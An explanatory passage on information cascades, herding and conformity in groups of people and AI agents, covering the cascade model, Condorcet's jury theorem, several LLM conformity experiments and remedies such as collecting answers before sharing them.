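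The first agent has only its own signal, so it follows that signal. The second agent can infer the first agent's signal from that agent's choice. If its own signal agrees, it makes the same choice. If its own signal differs, each answer has one signal in its favor, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. In the 1992 paper, such an agent tosses a coin, but the calculation is simpler if it follows its own signal. The first two choices then reveal the first two signals exactly.

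The third agent's decision depends on whether the first two agents made the same choice. If their choices differ, their signals cancel out and the third agent has only its own signal to go on, as the first did. If both chose A, the third agent chooses A whatever its own signal is, because even a signal for B would leave A ahead by two to one.

The fourth agent knows this, so it learns nothing from the third agent's choice. It faces the same decision as the third agent did, and so does every later agent. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) explains that an agent that sees a lead of three or more can discount the later choices as copies, but is still left with a lead of two. An agent that sees 999 votes for A therefore has no better evidence than one that sees two.

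The outcome therefore depends on the order of the signals. For example, everyone chooses A if the first four signals arrive as A, A, B, B, but everyone chooses B if the same four arrive as B, B, A, A.

### The chance of a wrong cascade

To find the probability *W* that the cascade is wrong, take the agents in pairs. Both signals in the first pair are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)², which starts a wrong cascade. Both are right with probability *p*², which starts a correct one. With probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) they disagree, and the process begins again with the next pair. So

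*W* = (1 − *p*)² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*W*.

Since 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*) equals *p*² + (1 − *p*)², the solution is

*W* = (1 − *p*)²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

If each signal is right two times in three, the chance of a wrong cascade, *W*, is (1/9)/(4/9 + 1/9), or 20%. An agent working alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so each agent is right to follow the others. But the group uses very little of what its members know. On average, only 3.6 agents act on their own signals before a cascade starts, and the chance that ten agents choose without starting one is under 2%.

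The table compares a cascade with a majority vote among eleven agents that answer independently.

| Accuracy of each signal | One agent alone is wrong | Cascade is wrong | Majority of 11 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 40% | 37% |
| 60% | 40% | 31% | 25% |
| 67% | 33% | 20% | 12% |
| 80% | 20% | 6% | 1% |

When agents vote independently, adding voters makes the majority more reliable. With 101 agents whose signals are each right two times in three, the majority is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. With signals of the same accuracy, the cascade is wrong 20% of the time, whether it has a hundred agents or a million.

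Small changes in how agents behave make a large difference. If undecided agents toss a coin, as in the 1992 paper, the chance of a wrong cascade at *p* = 2/3 rises from 20% to 29%, because the second agent sometimes copies the first and so hides a signal that disagreed. Bikhchandani and colleagues show in their 2021 review that a little overconfidence can help by preventing this. A second agent that slightly overrates its own evidence will follow it instead of tossing a coin, so everyone from the third agent on decides better on average.

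Making the first agent more accurate can make the group less accurate. Suppose the first agent is right 68% of the time and every other agent is right two times in three. Whenever the second agent disagrees with the first, it has reason to defer, and so does every later agent. The whole group then copies the first agent and is wrong 32% of the time, compared with 20% if the first agent were only as accurate as the rest.

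### What breaks a cascade

A cascade can form only when agents see each other's choices but not the evidence behind them. If each review agent posted its test results along with its vote, the third agent's failed tests would count in every later decision. The shared evidence would grow as more agents joined, and the group would almost certainly settle on the right answer. The agents would still become a herd, all voting the same way, but a long enough run of contrary results could change their votes.

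Choices are too coarse to show the evidence behind them. A vote of "safe" looks the same whether the agent is 51% or 99% sure. Agents can avoid this by reporting probabilities. Suppose each signal is correct with probability *p* = 2/3, and an agent already knows of two signals for A. It will put the probability of A at 89% if its own signal also favours A, and at 67% if it favours B, so the next agent can tell which signal it had.

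However, adding a few more options doesn't always help. The 2021 review gives an example in which signals are right 70% of the time and agents can answer 0, 1/2 or 1, with a penalty equal to the squared distance from the truth, which is either 0 or 1. An agent that answers 0 or 1 expects a penalty of at least 0.3, while answering 1/2 always brings a penalty of 0.25. The first agent therefore answers 1/2 whatever its signal is. The second agent learns nothing from this and does the same, as does every later agent. With only two options, the first agent would have revealed its signal. Giving review agents an "unsure" button could likewise leave a group with no information if the penalty for a wrong vote is high enough.

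Even with unlimited options, a group can settle on a wrong answer if only an exact answer counts. In Banerjee's model, the truth is a point on a line from 0 to 1. Some agents have no signal. The others have one that is either exactly right or pure noise, and they can't tell which. An agent that picks a point between a predecessor's choice and its own signal gives up the chance of an exact match, so agents copy exactly, and the group can settle on a wrong point. Agents searching for the one code change that broke a program are in a similar position, since naming a change halfway between two suspects is useless.

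Signals in the model also have limited strength. At *p* = 2/3, a lead of two makes the favoured answer four times as likely as the other, and no single signal is strong enough to outweigh that. An agent whose evidence was more than 80% reliable would go against the crowd, and later agents would infer from its dissent that it had strong evidence. If signals can be arbitrarily strong, and very strong ones turn up from time to time, a wrong run will eventually end. An agent that can run a decisive test has a signal of this kind.

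A cascade rests on so little evidence that a small amount of new public evidence can overturn it. In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of occasional public signals that are no better than the agents' own. With *p* = 0.75, the chance that a group is in the correct cascade by the thousandth agent is 81% without public signals. It rises to 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand agents, and to 98% with ten.

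### The signal-guessing experiment

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model on people. An experimenter chose one of two urns out of sight. Each participant saw a private draw from it, then publicly predicted which urn it was, and earned money for being right. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early predictions favored one urn, but the sequences were too short to show much about how long a cascade lasts. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment, added a version that rewarded people for agreeing with others, and also observed substantial cascades. Agents whose training rewards agreement might have a similar reason to ignore their own evidence, in addition to the one in the model.

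Whether language models do the same depends on how they weigh evidence. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that language-model agents that follow a Bayesian procedure enter a cascade after a finite number of steps. But models may not follow such a procedure by default.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) estimated how much weight nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave to a private clue and to the choices of one to three advisers. The clue and each adviser were right 66.7% of the time in a medical task, 55% in a legal task and 70% in an investment task. A weight of 1 means that a model used the evidence exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

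| Task | Accuracy of clue and advisers | Weight on own clue | Weight on advisers | Followed own clue at a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | about 1.55 | 40% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | about 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | about 0.71 | 61% |

The models relied on others most when evidence was weakest, although the advisers' evidence was just as weak as their own. Under the cascade model, this is the worst time to do so, because a cascade built on 55% signals is already wrong 40% of the time. But the tasks differed in subject as well as accuracy, so the legal setting may also have had some effect. Because the advisers were fixed and supposedly independent, the experiment doesn't show whether a model would detect that the third of three matching votes was only a copy.

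Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found much less copying. They used four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon to repeat an experiment first run on 32 finance professionals in London. Traders took turns to buy, sell or pass on an asset worth either 0 or 100, and each had a private signal that was right 70% of the time. The models followed their own signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades made up 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the models ignored a signal, they traded against the crowd.

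The asset's price explains part of this. In one treatment, the price moved after each trade to reflect what that trade had revealed, much as a reported probability would, so following one's own signal was always best. In another, the price moved more slowly, and following others was sometimes more profitable. Hansen and Lee found that the models relied too heavily on their own signals to take full advantage of these opportunities, and remained reluctant to follow the herd even when instructions explained when to do so. This reluctance costs the individual trader money, but in a cascade model it would make each choice more informative to later agents.

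These experiments tested different models on different tasks, so neither refutes the other. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also describes the early evidence as mixed and notes that no experiment has yet tested whether agents herd more under stress.

### Forty-eight unknown songs

Testing a model with a fixed set of advisers can show how it responds to others, but not what happens when its response becomes evidence for the next agent. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested this by adapting Music Lab, an experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. The original experiment assigned people to separate online music markets, or "worlds", that each offered the same 48 unfamiliar songs. In some worlds, people could see how often earlier visitors had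 downloaded each song. The songs' success was more unequal in those worlds, and harder to predict from one world to the next, than when the download counts were hidden.

Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new songs, which no model could have read about in training, and presented them as titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite genres. The agent saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Every recommendation added one to that song's count before the next agent's turn.

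The researchers tested 13 models, and each world contained agents from one model only. For each model they ran:

- one independent world of 1,440 agents that saw no counts
- eight worlds of 720 agents that saw the counts, with the titles in random order
- eight worlds of 720 agents that saw the counts, with the most recommended titles first

That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. The independent world measures each song's appeal to a model without social influence, and the repeated worlds show how much outcomes depend on early chance.

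One measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares each song's share of recommendations in a social world, *p*ᵢ, with its share in the independent world, *q*ᵢ:

*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ).

The divergence is zero if the shares are identical. If two songs split the recommendations evenly in the independent world, an 80–20 split in another world gives a divergence of about 0.19, and a 95–5 split gives about 0.49. The other main measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds run in the same way.

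All 13 models diverged from their independent choices in both social conditions. Their average divergence was about nine times that of people in the original experiment when the titles were in random order, and about four times when they were ranked. Ranking increased divergence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5 came close to the human figure with ranked titles, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far.

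When titles were in random order, the eight models that did not reason before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as the five that did. When titles were ranked, they diverged 3.2 times as far. They were also nearly twice as unpredictable as the reasoning models and more than twice as unpredictable as people. The reasoning models were on average only slightly less predictable than people, and GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people when titles were ranked. Across all 13 models, those that scored higher on a general index of capability tended to diverge less and be more predictable.

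When titles were in random order, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted later ones better than the songs' independent appeal did for 12 of the 13 models. When titles were ranked, this was true for all 13. Among people, it was true only when titles were ranked.

Among people, popularity also tended to move closer to songs' independent appeal over time. Hashemi and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each world and found that the correlation between popularity and appeal rose in 15 of the 16 human worlds. The average rose from 0.63 to 0.77 when songs were not ranked, and from 0.58 to 0.66 when they were. Among the models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero when titles were ranked. Popularity among the models might still have moved closer to appeal in a longer run.

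These differ somewhat from the cascades in the 1992 model, where an agent has evidence and sets it aside. An agent choosing four titles out of 48 never reads most of the lyrics, so an unpopular song can lose because nobody looks at it. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents pick twelve songs instead of four, divergence and unpredictability both fell, though the main patterns remained. Agents miss evidence in a similar way when they open only the top few search results or the most popular software packages.

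There was also no correct song to choose, so the experiment measured how far agents moved from their independent tastes, not how often they were wrong. The comparison with people is loose because people listened to recordings, downloaded songs instead of recommending them, and chose how many to sample. The differences among the 13 models are better evidence because all of them had the same songs and instructions. But each population consisted of a single model, so the results may not apply to groups that mix models.

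### Counts, conversations and capability

Displaying counts may exaggerate how much models herd. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) examined an earlier herding experiment that told models how many peers had chosen each answer, and found that leading models recognized what the researchers were testing. When agents had to infer each other's opinions from a round-table discussion, herding shrank considerably and in some set-ups disappeared. Music Lab is well known, so some of Hashemi and colleagues' models may have recognized it too. Outside experiments, however, agents often see counts such as download numbers, ratings and vote tallies.

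Researchers also disagree about whether more capable models resist cascades. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that they are more vulnerable. In its experiments, agents with different roles assessed applications in turn, and among larger models the first agent's decision passed unchanged through the later ones. The paper suggests that capable models write more authoritative justifications, which are harder to resist.

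This evidence is not conclusive. The paper counts a case as a cascade if earlier agents' positions predict the final decision better than the evidence in the application does. Similar models reading the same application will tend to agree even if they never see each other's answers, and their shared reading may depend on details the paper's measure of the evidence leaves out. Running the later agents without the earlier verdicts would show how much of the agreement comes from copying. Capable models may also be better at resisting a bare number but worse at resisting a well-written argument.

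### Collecting answers before sharing them

The most direct remedy is to have agents answer before they see each other's choices. The 1992 paper suggests that a group may do better if the first *n* choices stay hidden until all *n* agents have made them. Suppose a hundred agents each have a signal that is right two times in three. If they choose in sequence and see all earlier choices, about 20 will be wrong on average. If the first 21 choose without seeing each other's choices and the other 79 adopt their majority answer, the average number wrong falls to about 11.

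In that arrangement, the first 21 agents give up the benefit of learning from others. People often can't take back a choice, but an agent can usually answer without seeing the other answers, then read them and revise its own. If the first 21 also adopt their majority answer, the expected number of agents that are wrong falls to between five and six. The arrangement requires more agents to gather evidence for themselves, and it helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes, as instances of one model may.

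When agents share their answers, they should also share the evidence, such as a test log or a measurement. Later agents can then combine what everyone found, provided they can tell when two reports rest on the same observation. A persuasive summary is a poor substitute because its wording can affect later decisions. In the experiments on applications, phrases such as "slightly elevated but acceptable" raised the rate of rejections by 23% compared with neutral wording of the same data. If agents can't pass on the evidence itself, a probability is more informative than a yes or no.

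The same reasoning supports hiding running counts until an agent has answered. Hiding them permanently would be a mistake when earlier choices carry information, since even a cascade built on signals that are correct 67% of the time is right more often than an agent working alone. If counts must stay visible, listing the options in random order may still help, given how much ranking increased divergence in the song experiment.

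Some decisions have to happen in sequence. The 2021 review describes how judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority so that the most respected would not sway the rest. Agents can likewise decide in order from least to most accurate. This keeps the most accurate agent from starting a cascade immediately, but a cascade can still form before that agent's turn unless each later agent has better evidence than all earlier agents combined.

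## Copying the majority

When agents answer before they see each other's choices, they produce a majority that other agents can follow. Whether following it makes them more accurate depends partly on why they do it. Researchers use the word "conformity" for several kinds of behaviour, as *Conformity in mate choice* points out, and three of them matter here:

- An agent can follow a majority because it is evidence. Ten agents that each tested a patch are less likely to be wrong than one, so their vote is informative about the patch.
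- An agent can have a conformist bias, favouring the most common option by more than its share, whatever the cause.
- An agent can agree under social pressure. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often gave up a correct judgment once a unanimous group contradicted them.

Conformist bias and pressure to conform are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same choice. Suppose seven of ten peers choose A and three choose B, and each peer is independently right 60% of the time. The odds that A is right are then 1.5⁴, or about five to one, so an agent that has no other evidence and picks the likelier answer will always choose A. This fits the definition of conformist bias because the agent chooses A more often than A's 70% share among its peers, but no pressure is involved.

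Changing what the agent knows about its peers helps separate the evidence their agreement provides from the pressure to agree with them. If the agent knew that all seven had copied a single source, their agreement would be much weaker evidence, but the pressure would remain. Letting the agent answer in private would remove only the pressure.

### When a majority is accurate

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more accurate than a single voter. Suppose 11 agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which has probability

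Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ,

where *k* runs from 6 to 11 and C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* agents are right. This comes to about 75%. With 101 such agents, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

*Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals* gives two conditions for copying the majority to work: the individuals must do better than chance, and their decisions must be independent. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 25% of the time and a majority of 101 only 2% of the time, so adding agents makes the vote less accurate. If agents share a model and its mistakes, or an informational cascade has led them to copy each other, their decisions are not independent, and a large majority may provide little more evidence than one vote.

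Even when both conditions hold, the majority's share is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Each vote multiplies the odds in favor of its answer by 1.5, so only the lead in votes matters. A 56 to 45 majority is as strong as an 11 to 0 majority, and either is right about 99% of the time. An agent that responds only to shares would treat 56 to 45 as nearly a tie.

### The conformist equation

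The standard model of conformist bias, which goes back to Boyd and Richerson, does depend on shares. Each learner looks at three agents chosen at random and copies them if they all agree. If they split two to one, an unbiased learner takes the majority answer two times in three. A conformist learner does so with probability (2 + *D*)/3, where *D* is the strength of the bias, from 0 to 1. If *p* is the share of right answers, the expected share after one round is

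*p*′ = *p*³ + (2 + *D*)*p*²(1 − *p*) + (1 − *D*)*p*(1 − *p*)²,

which simplifies to

*p*′ = *p* + *Dp*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

The last term is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below. Conformist copying therefore raises accuracy if most agents start out right, and removes the right answer if most start out wrong. With *D* = 1, if 60% of agents start with the right answer, that share rises to 65% after one round and 97% after five. If 40% start with it, the share falls to 35% after one round and 3% after five.

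In a small group, the majority can be wrong by luck even when every agent is better than chance. If the 11 agents in Condorcet's example all adopt their majority answer, their average accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, whereas copying a random agent would leave it at 60%. But all 11 will be wrong in the remaining 25% of cases.

### When the right answer changes

In *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, Henrich and Boyd (1998) discuss an objection from John Tooby. Just after the world changes, the newly correct answer is rare, so conformist learners will tend to avoid it.

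A simple model with two possible answers shows how serious this can be. In each round, some agents test for themselves and are right 90% of the time, while the rest copy, either at random or with *D* = 1. After a long stable period in which most agents are right, the correct answer switches.

| Agents that test in each round | How the rest copy | Accuracy before the change | Rounds until most are right again |
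|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | At random | 90% | 7 |
| 10% | Conformist | 99% | Never |
| 20% | At random | 90% | 4 |
| 20% | Conformist | 98% | 7 |

Conformist copying removes the testers' occasional mistakes while the world is stable, but after the change it also removes most of their discoveries. If only 10% of agents test, the new answer never reaches more than about 13% of a large population.

Henrich and Boyd ran 152 simulations in which natural selection acted on both the strength of conformist bias (*D*) and the amount of copying. Strong conformity evolved under a wide range of conditions. *D* stayed close to 1 when the environment had an 80% to 98% chance of remaining the same from one generation to the next, and dropped sharply only when that chance fell below about 60%. Conformity was less useful when individual learning was little better than guessing, because the majority knew little.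 It was also less useful without migration, because newcomers had the most to learn and most members of an isolated group already behaved correctly.

However, learners in these simulations copied less when the environment changed more often. The share of learning that was social fell from 67% at 98% stability to 20% at 70% stability. This only partly answers Tooby's objection, because it relies on learners adjusting this way. Developers usually decide how often AI agents run tests, and they may not increase testing when the environment starts to change faster.

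Conformity can also be harmful in a stable world if agents have different needs. Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity*, found that conformity helps when the same behaviour is best for the learner and for those it copies. Otherwise, the learner's best option is likely to be rare among them. For example, an agent fixing a program for an unusual operating system may need a setting that most other agents are right to avoid.

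### How much people conform

People seem to conform in the strict sense only under some conditions. *The evolutionary basis of human social learning* (Morgan, Rendell and colleagues, 2011) reports four experiments with 255 people. In one, 57 people judged whether two drawings showed the same shape from different angles, then saw the decisions of up to 12 others and could change their answer. They switched disproportionately often to the majority's answer only when many others had answered, the majority was well above one half, and they had little confidence in their own judgment.

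This was sensible, because people with low confidence were more likely to be wrong. In another of the experiments, people became less willing to rely on one or three others as they gained practice, but no less willing to rely on five.

Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, varied how many of the cards on display at a zoo had writing or drawings on them, and found only weak or proportional conformity in visitors' own cards. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* questions whether researchers have strong evidence of strict conformist bias, since other habits, such as copying experts, can produce similar patterns in a population.

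### A thousand agents agreeing

This bias is easier to find in language models. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) randomly assigned each agent in a group one of two arbitrary options. They then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it the others' current choices and asked it to choose again. The prompt didn't ask the agents to agree. *Science Advances* published the work in 2026, which led to reports such as Öz's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026).

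For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

*P* = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1].

Here *m* is the first option's share minus the second's, and *β* is what the researchers call the majority force. When *β* is 0, the agent chooses at random. When *β* is above 1, the agent chooses an option with a small majority more often than that option's share, which is a conformist bias. For example, if *β* is 2 and 60% of agents hold an option, the next agent chooses it 69% of the time.

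Full agreement needs a majority force, *β*, of roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models, *β* fell as groups grew, which limited how large a group could reach full agreement. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no sign of reaching its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

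This ability is useful when agents only need to make the same choice. But because neither option was better, the experiment doesn't show whether agreement made the agents more accurate or less accurate.

### Agreeing against their own leaning

A follow-up looked at options that models do have views about. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They added a term *h* for the model's own leaning, which is positive if it prefers the first opinion:

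*P* = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

Suppose *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2. An agent facing an evenly split group then picks the first opinion 69% of the time, and a population that starts evenly split will settle on that opinion. But if more than about 71% of agents start with the second opinion, the population will settle with about 94% supporting the second, even though every agent still leans toward the first as much as before.

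A population can remain in such a state for a long time if *β* is above 1 and the size of *h* is less than

√(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*),

which is about 0.27 when *β* = 2. De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Simulations that started with 95% of agents on the less favoured side supported the prediction.

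Groups of 50 Gemma agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When they started evenly split, they settled on self-identification. When 35 of the 50 started with biological sex, some runs ended with each option, and when 45 did, nearly all runs stayed with biological sex. Gemma agents choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always settled on renewable energy, even when few of them supported it at the start.

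A temporary majority can have a lasting effect. In one experiment, researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50 and later removed them, but the group kept the opinion those agents had promoted. A wrong claim could likewise survive after the agents that introduced it have gone.

However, these agents had little to go on except the majority. Each agent had to choose using a prompt that listed the other agents' opinions but included no arguments and no record of its own earlier choice. Many of the pairs also concern values or tastes, so agents that settle on the option they leaned against haven't necessarily made a mistake.

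Models may be harder to persuade when they have a position to defend. On moral questions, *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that less capable models gave way almost in proportion to the number of opponents, whereas more capable ones mostly held out until everybody disagreed. The paper says that headcount is not evidence. That claim seems too strong for factual questions, where Condorcet's jury theorem shows that headcount can be evidence if the voters are independent and better than chance.

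### Misleading and correcting

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compares the harm from wrong majorities with the benefit from right ones. Four models with seven to nine billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions alone, then answered them again after seeing the answers of six simulated peers. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six gave either the right answer or the same wrong one.

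When all peers were wrong, models that had been right changed to a wrong answer 62.9% of the time, up from 15.6% in the baseline condition. When all peers were right, models that had been wrong changed to the right answer 51.5% of the time, up from 32.7%. Agreement among wrong peers therefore had a larger effect (47 percentage points) than agreement among right peers (19 points).

The baseline exaggerates this difference because three of the six peers already gave the right answer, so changing to six wrong votes is a much bigger shift than changing to six right ones. Comparing only the unanimous groups leaves a smaller gap, 62.9% against 51.5%. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and that the peers gave no reasons that might have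 helped it.

A larger experiment found the opposite pattern. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on general knowledge (MMLU), difficult science (GPQA) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). The table shows what happened when simulated peers unanimously disagreed with a model's first answer.

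| Questions | Model was right, peers wrong: gave up its answer | Model was wrong, peers right: adopted their answer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 60% |
| GPQA | 59% | 70% |
| SimpleQA | 82% | 94% |

These models were easier to correct than to mislead on all three sets, so the title of Qu and colleagues' paper probably doesn't hold for language models in general. But wrong majorities did a lot of damage in both experiments. On MMLU, models switched from a right answer to a wrong peer's answer 11% of the time when there was one such peer, and 23% of the time when there were four. Peers that sounded certain were less persuasive than peers that stated the same answer plainly.

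Switching to a unanimous answer can be sound reasoning. If peers are independent and reasonably accurate, an agent that disagrees with all of them is usually wrong. The models had no way of knowing that the researchers had deliberately made the peers wrong.

A wrong majority can also make existing mistakes look more convincing. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, 57% of initially wrong answers changed to the wrong answer all the peers had given. This turned mistakes scattered over several options, which a vote might have exposed, into a single shared mistake.

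### When one agent has the decisive fact

In all of these experiments, the peers offered opinions and little or no evidence. Agents in a real group often know different things, and the majority may be wrong because of how the facts are distributed. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of Ana, and each also knows a different point in favour of Ben. Each agent knows three points for Ana and only one for Ben, so all four vote for Ana. Together, though, they know four points for Ben, so he is the better candidate if the points are equally important.

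Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Anthropic ran 400 such cases per model, in which four agents discussed a choice, such as whom to hire or what property to buy, and then voted. A majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups of its best model, Mythos 5, but only 17% to 36% of the time in groups of the other models. A single coin toss for the whole group would have been right 50% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty came from sharing the facts or acting on them.

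Studies of people have found similar failures. Discussion tends to return to what everybody already knows, and people either don't mention the facts that only they have or don't press them once the group seems to agree. To solve a hidden profile, an agent that has the decisive fact must therefore hold out against the majority, and the others must give up their view when they hear that fact.

### Resistance and receptivity

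One way to protect agents from wrong majorities is to make them harder to sway. Hussain and Nielbo define a model's resistance as the rate at which it keeps a right answer when its peers give wrong ones. They argue that researchers should also measure receptivity, the rate at which a model switches from a wrong answer to its peers' right one.

The researchers tested five instructions meant to reduce conformity, and all of them lowered receptivity on all three sets of questions. The strongest, called Reflection, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. To avoid this loss, they designed one instruction that told the model to favour neither its own answer nor the majority's, and to change its answer only for a reason it could name. It still lowered receptivity by 10.7 points, while raising resistance by 4.9. When they plotted resistance against receptivity,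 the results for the five instructions and for no instruction lay close to a straight line, which they call a frontier.

This happens because an instruction gives the model no new evidence about who is right. Anthropic makes a similar argument about a single "dial" between scepticism and trust. Agents that trust too readily will follow an unreliable source, but making them all more sceptical also makes them more likely to dismiss the one colleague with the decisive fact.

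Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the peers are wrong. On these figures, Reflection improves accuracy on questions like those in MMLU only if the agent is right about twice as often as its peers when they disagree (15.3/7.9). This could be true if the peers have all copied one bad source or are trying to mislead the agent, but it would rarely be true in a group of equally capable, independent agents. On SimpleQA, Reflection raised resistance by 10 points and lowered receptivity by 8, so the agent would need to be right only 0.8 times as often as its peers.

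Hussain and Nielbo improved both rates in some subjects by having models reason step by step before answering, with the peers' answers in view. In the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In the 37 subjects that depend mostly on memory, neither changed significantly. On GPQA, where the models could rarely complete the reasoning correctly, resistance rose but receptivity fell by 10 points. The researchers divided the subjects after seeing the overall pattern, but an independent rater who knew only the criterion classified 56 of the 57 the same way.

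They recommend that agents work out an answer before seeing their peers' answers, but they didn't test that order, and Qu and colleagues' results suggest a risk. When their smaller models reasoned both before and after seeing unanimous peers, wrong majorities misled them less often (37% of the time instead of 64%), but right majorities also corrected them less often. This may be because a model's first chain of reasoning stayed in the conversation, and the model kept relying on it even when it was wrong. Running the code or looking up the source would give the agent evidence that doesn't depend on its own reasoning. Hussain and Nielbo expect such checks to improve both resistance and receptivity, but they haven't tested this.

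## Copying the successful and trusting the reliable

A majority vote gives every agent the same weight, but an agent that knows something about its peers can be more selective. Suppose five coding agents have each proposed a fix for a crash, and a sixth has to pick one. It can take the fix from the agent with the best test results, which is payoff bias. It can take the fix from the agent whose work the others reuse most. This is prestige bias, a preference for copying whoever others copy, consult or defer to. Or it can apply a fix and see whether the program still crashes.

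Only the last option involves examining the fix itself. Payoff bias relies on a score, and prestige bias relies on how other people behave towards the person a learner might copy, which *Formalising prestige bias* calls a second-order cue. Both take much less work than testing everything, but they preserve accuracy only if the score or the cue depends on who is right.

### When copying high scorers works

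The argument for payoff bias assumes that learners can see who succeeded, that the score measures what they care about, and that whatever they copy caused the success.

All three held in an experiment reported in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave 3,450 people six images with a hidden order. People compared two images at a time, and any pair in the wrong order swapped places. Sorting the images with fewer comparisons earned a higher score, up to a theoretical maximum of 1.

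Twenty populations each ran for 12 generations. The first generation worked alone. Each later participant chose up to three of eight members of the previous generation to learn from, then explained and demonstrated their own method for the next generation. In half the populations, participants could see how well those eight had scored before choosing, and in the other half they couldn't. Over the last four generations, the average score was 0.51 where people saw scores and 0.43 where they didn't. People working alone averaged 0.33.

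Two methods were by far the most common. Selection sort always makes the same 15 comparisons and always works. In gnome sort, each comparison depends on the results of earlier ones, so it can finish in as few as five, but it is harder to explain and learn. Only 13% of people working alone used it. By the end, selection sort dominated nine of the ten populations that chose without seeing scores, and gnome sort dominated eight of the ten that saw them.

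About 65% of people who learned from a high performer did not become high performers themselves. Selective copying can make up for these failures. Suppose 13% of people use a method, and an attempt to learn it succeeds 35% of the time. If everyone copies at random, only 0.13 × 0.35, or about 5%, will use it in the next generation, and it will soon die out. If each learner instead looks at eight people and copies any who use the method, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.87⁸, or about 67%. The share then rises to 0.67 × 0.35, or about 24%, and eventually settles at about a third.

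In a follow-up, people practised alone for as many trials as four generations would have had. They did better than the populations that chose whom to copy without seeing scores, but worse than those that saw scores.

### Lucky winners

A visible score can still mislead if luck affects it. Suppose a bug crashes a program in a quarter of its runs, and an unrelated network fault spoils a fifth of all runs. A correct fix will then pass 80% of runs, and a useless one will pass 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%. Each agent runs its own fix ten times and reports how many runs passed. One agent has the correct fix, and *m* others have useless ones. The probability that at least one useless fix outscores the correct one is

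1 − Σ *P*(*k*)*Q*(*k*)ᵐ,

where *P*(*k*) is the probability that the correct fix passes exactly *k* runs, *Q*(*k*) is the probability that a useless fix passes *k* or fewer, and *k* runs from 0 to 10.

| Useless fixes in the comparison | Risk with 10 runs each | Risk with 100 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 9 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 99 | 74% | 3% |

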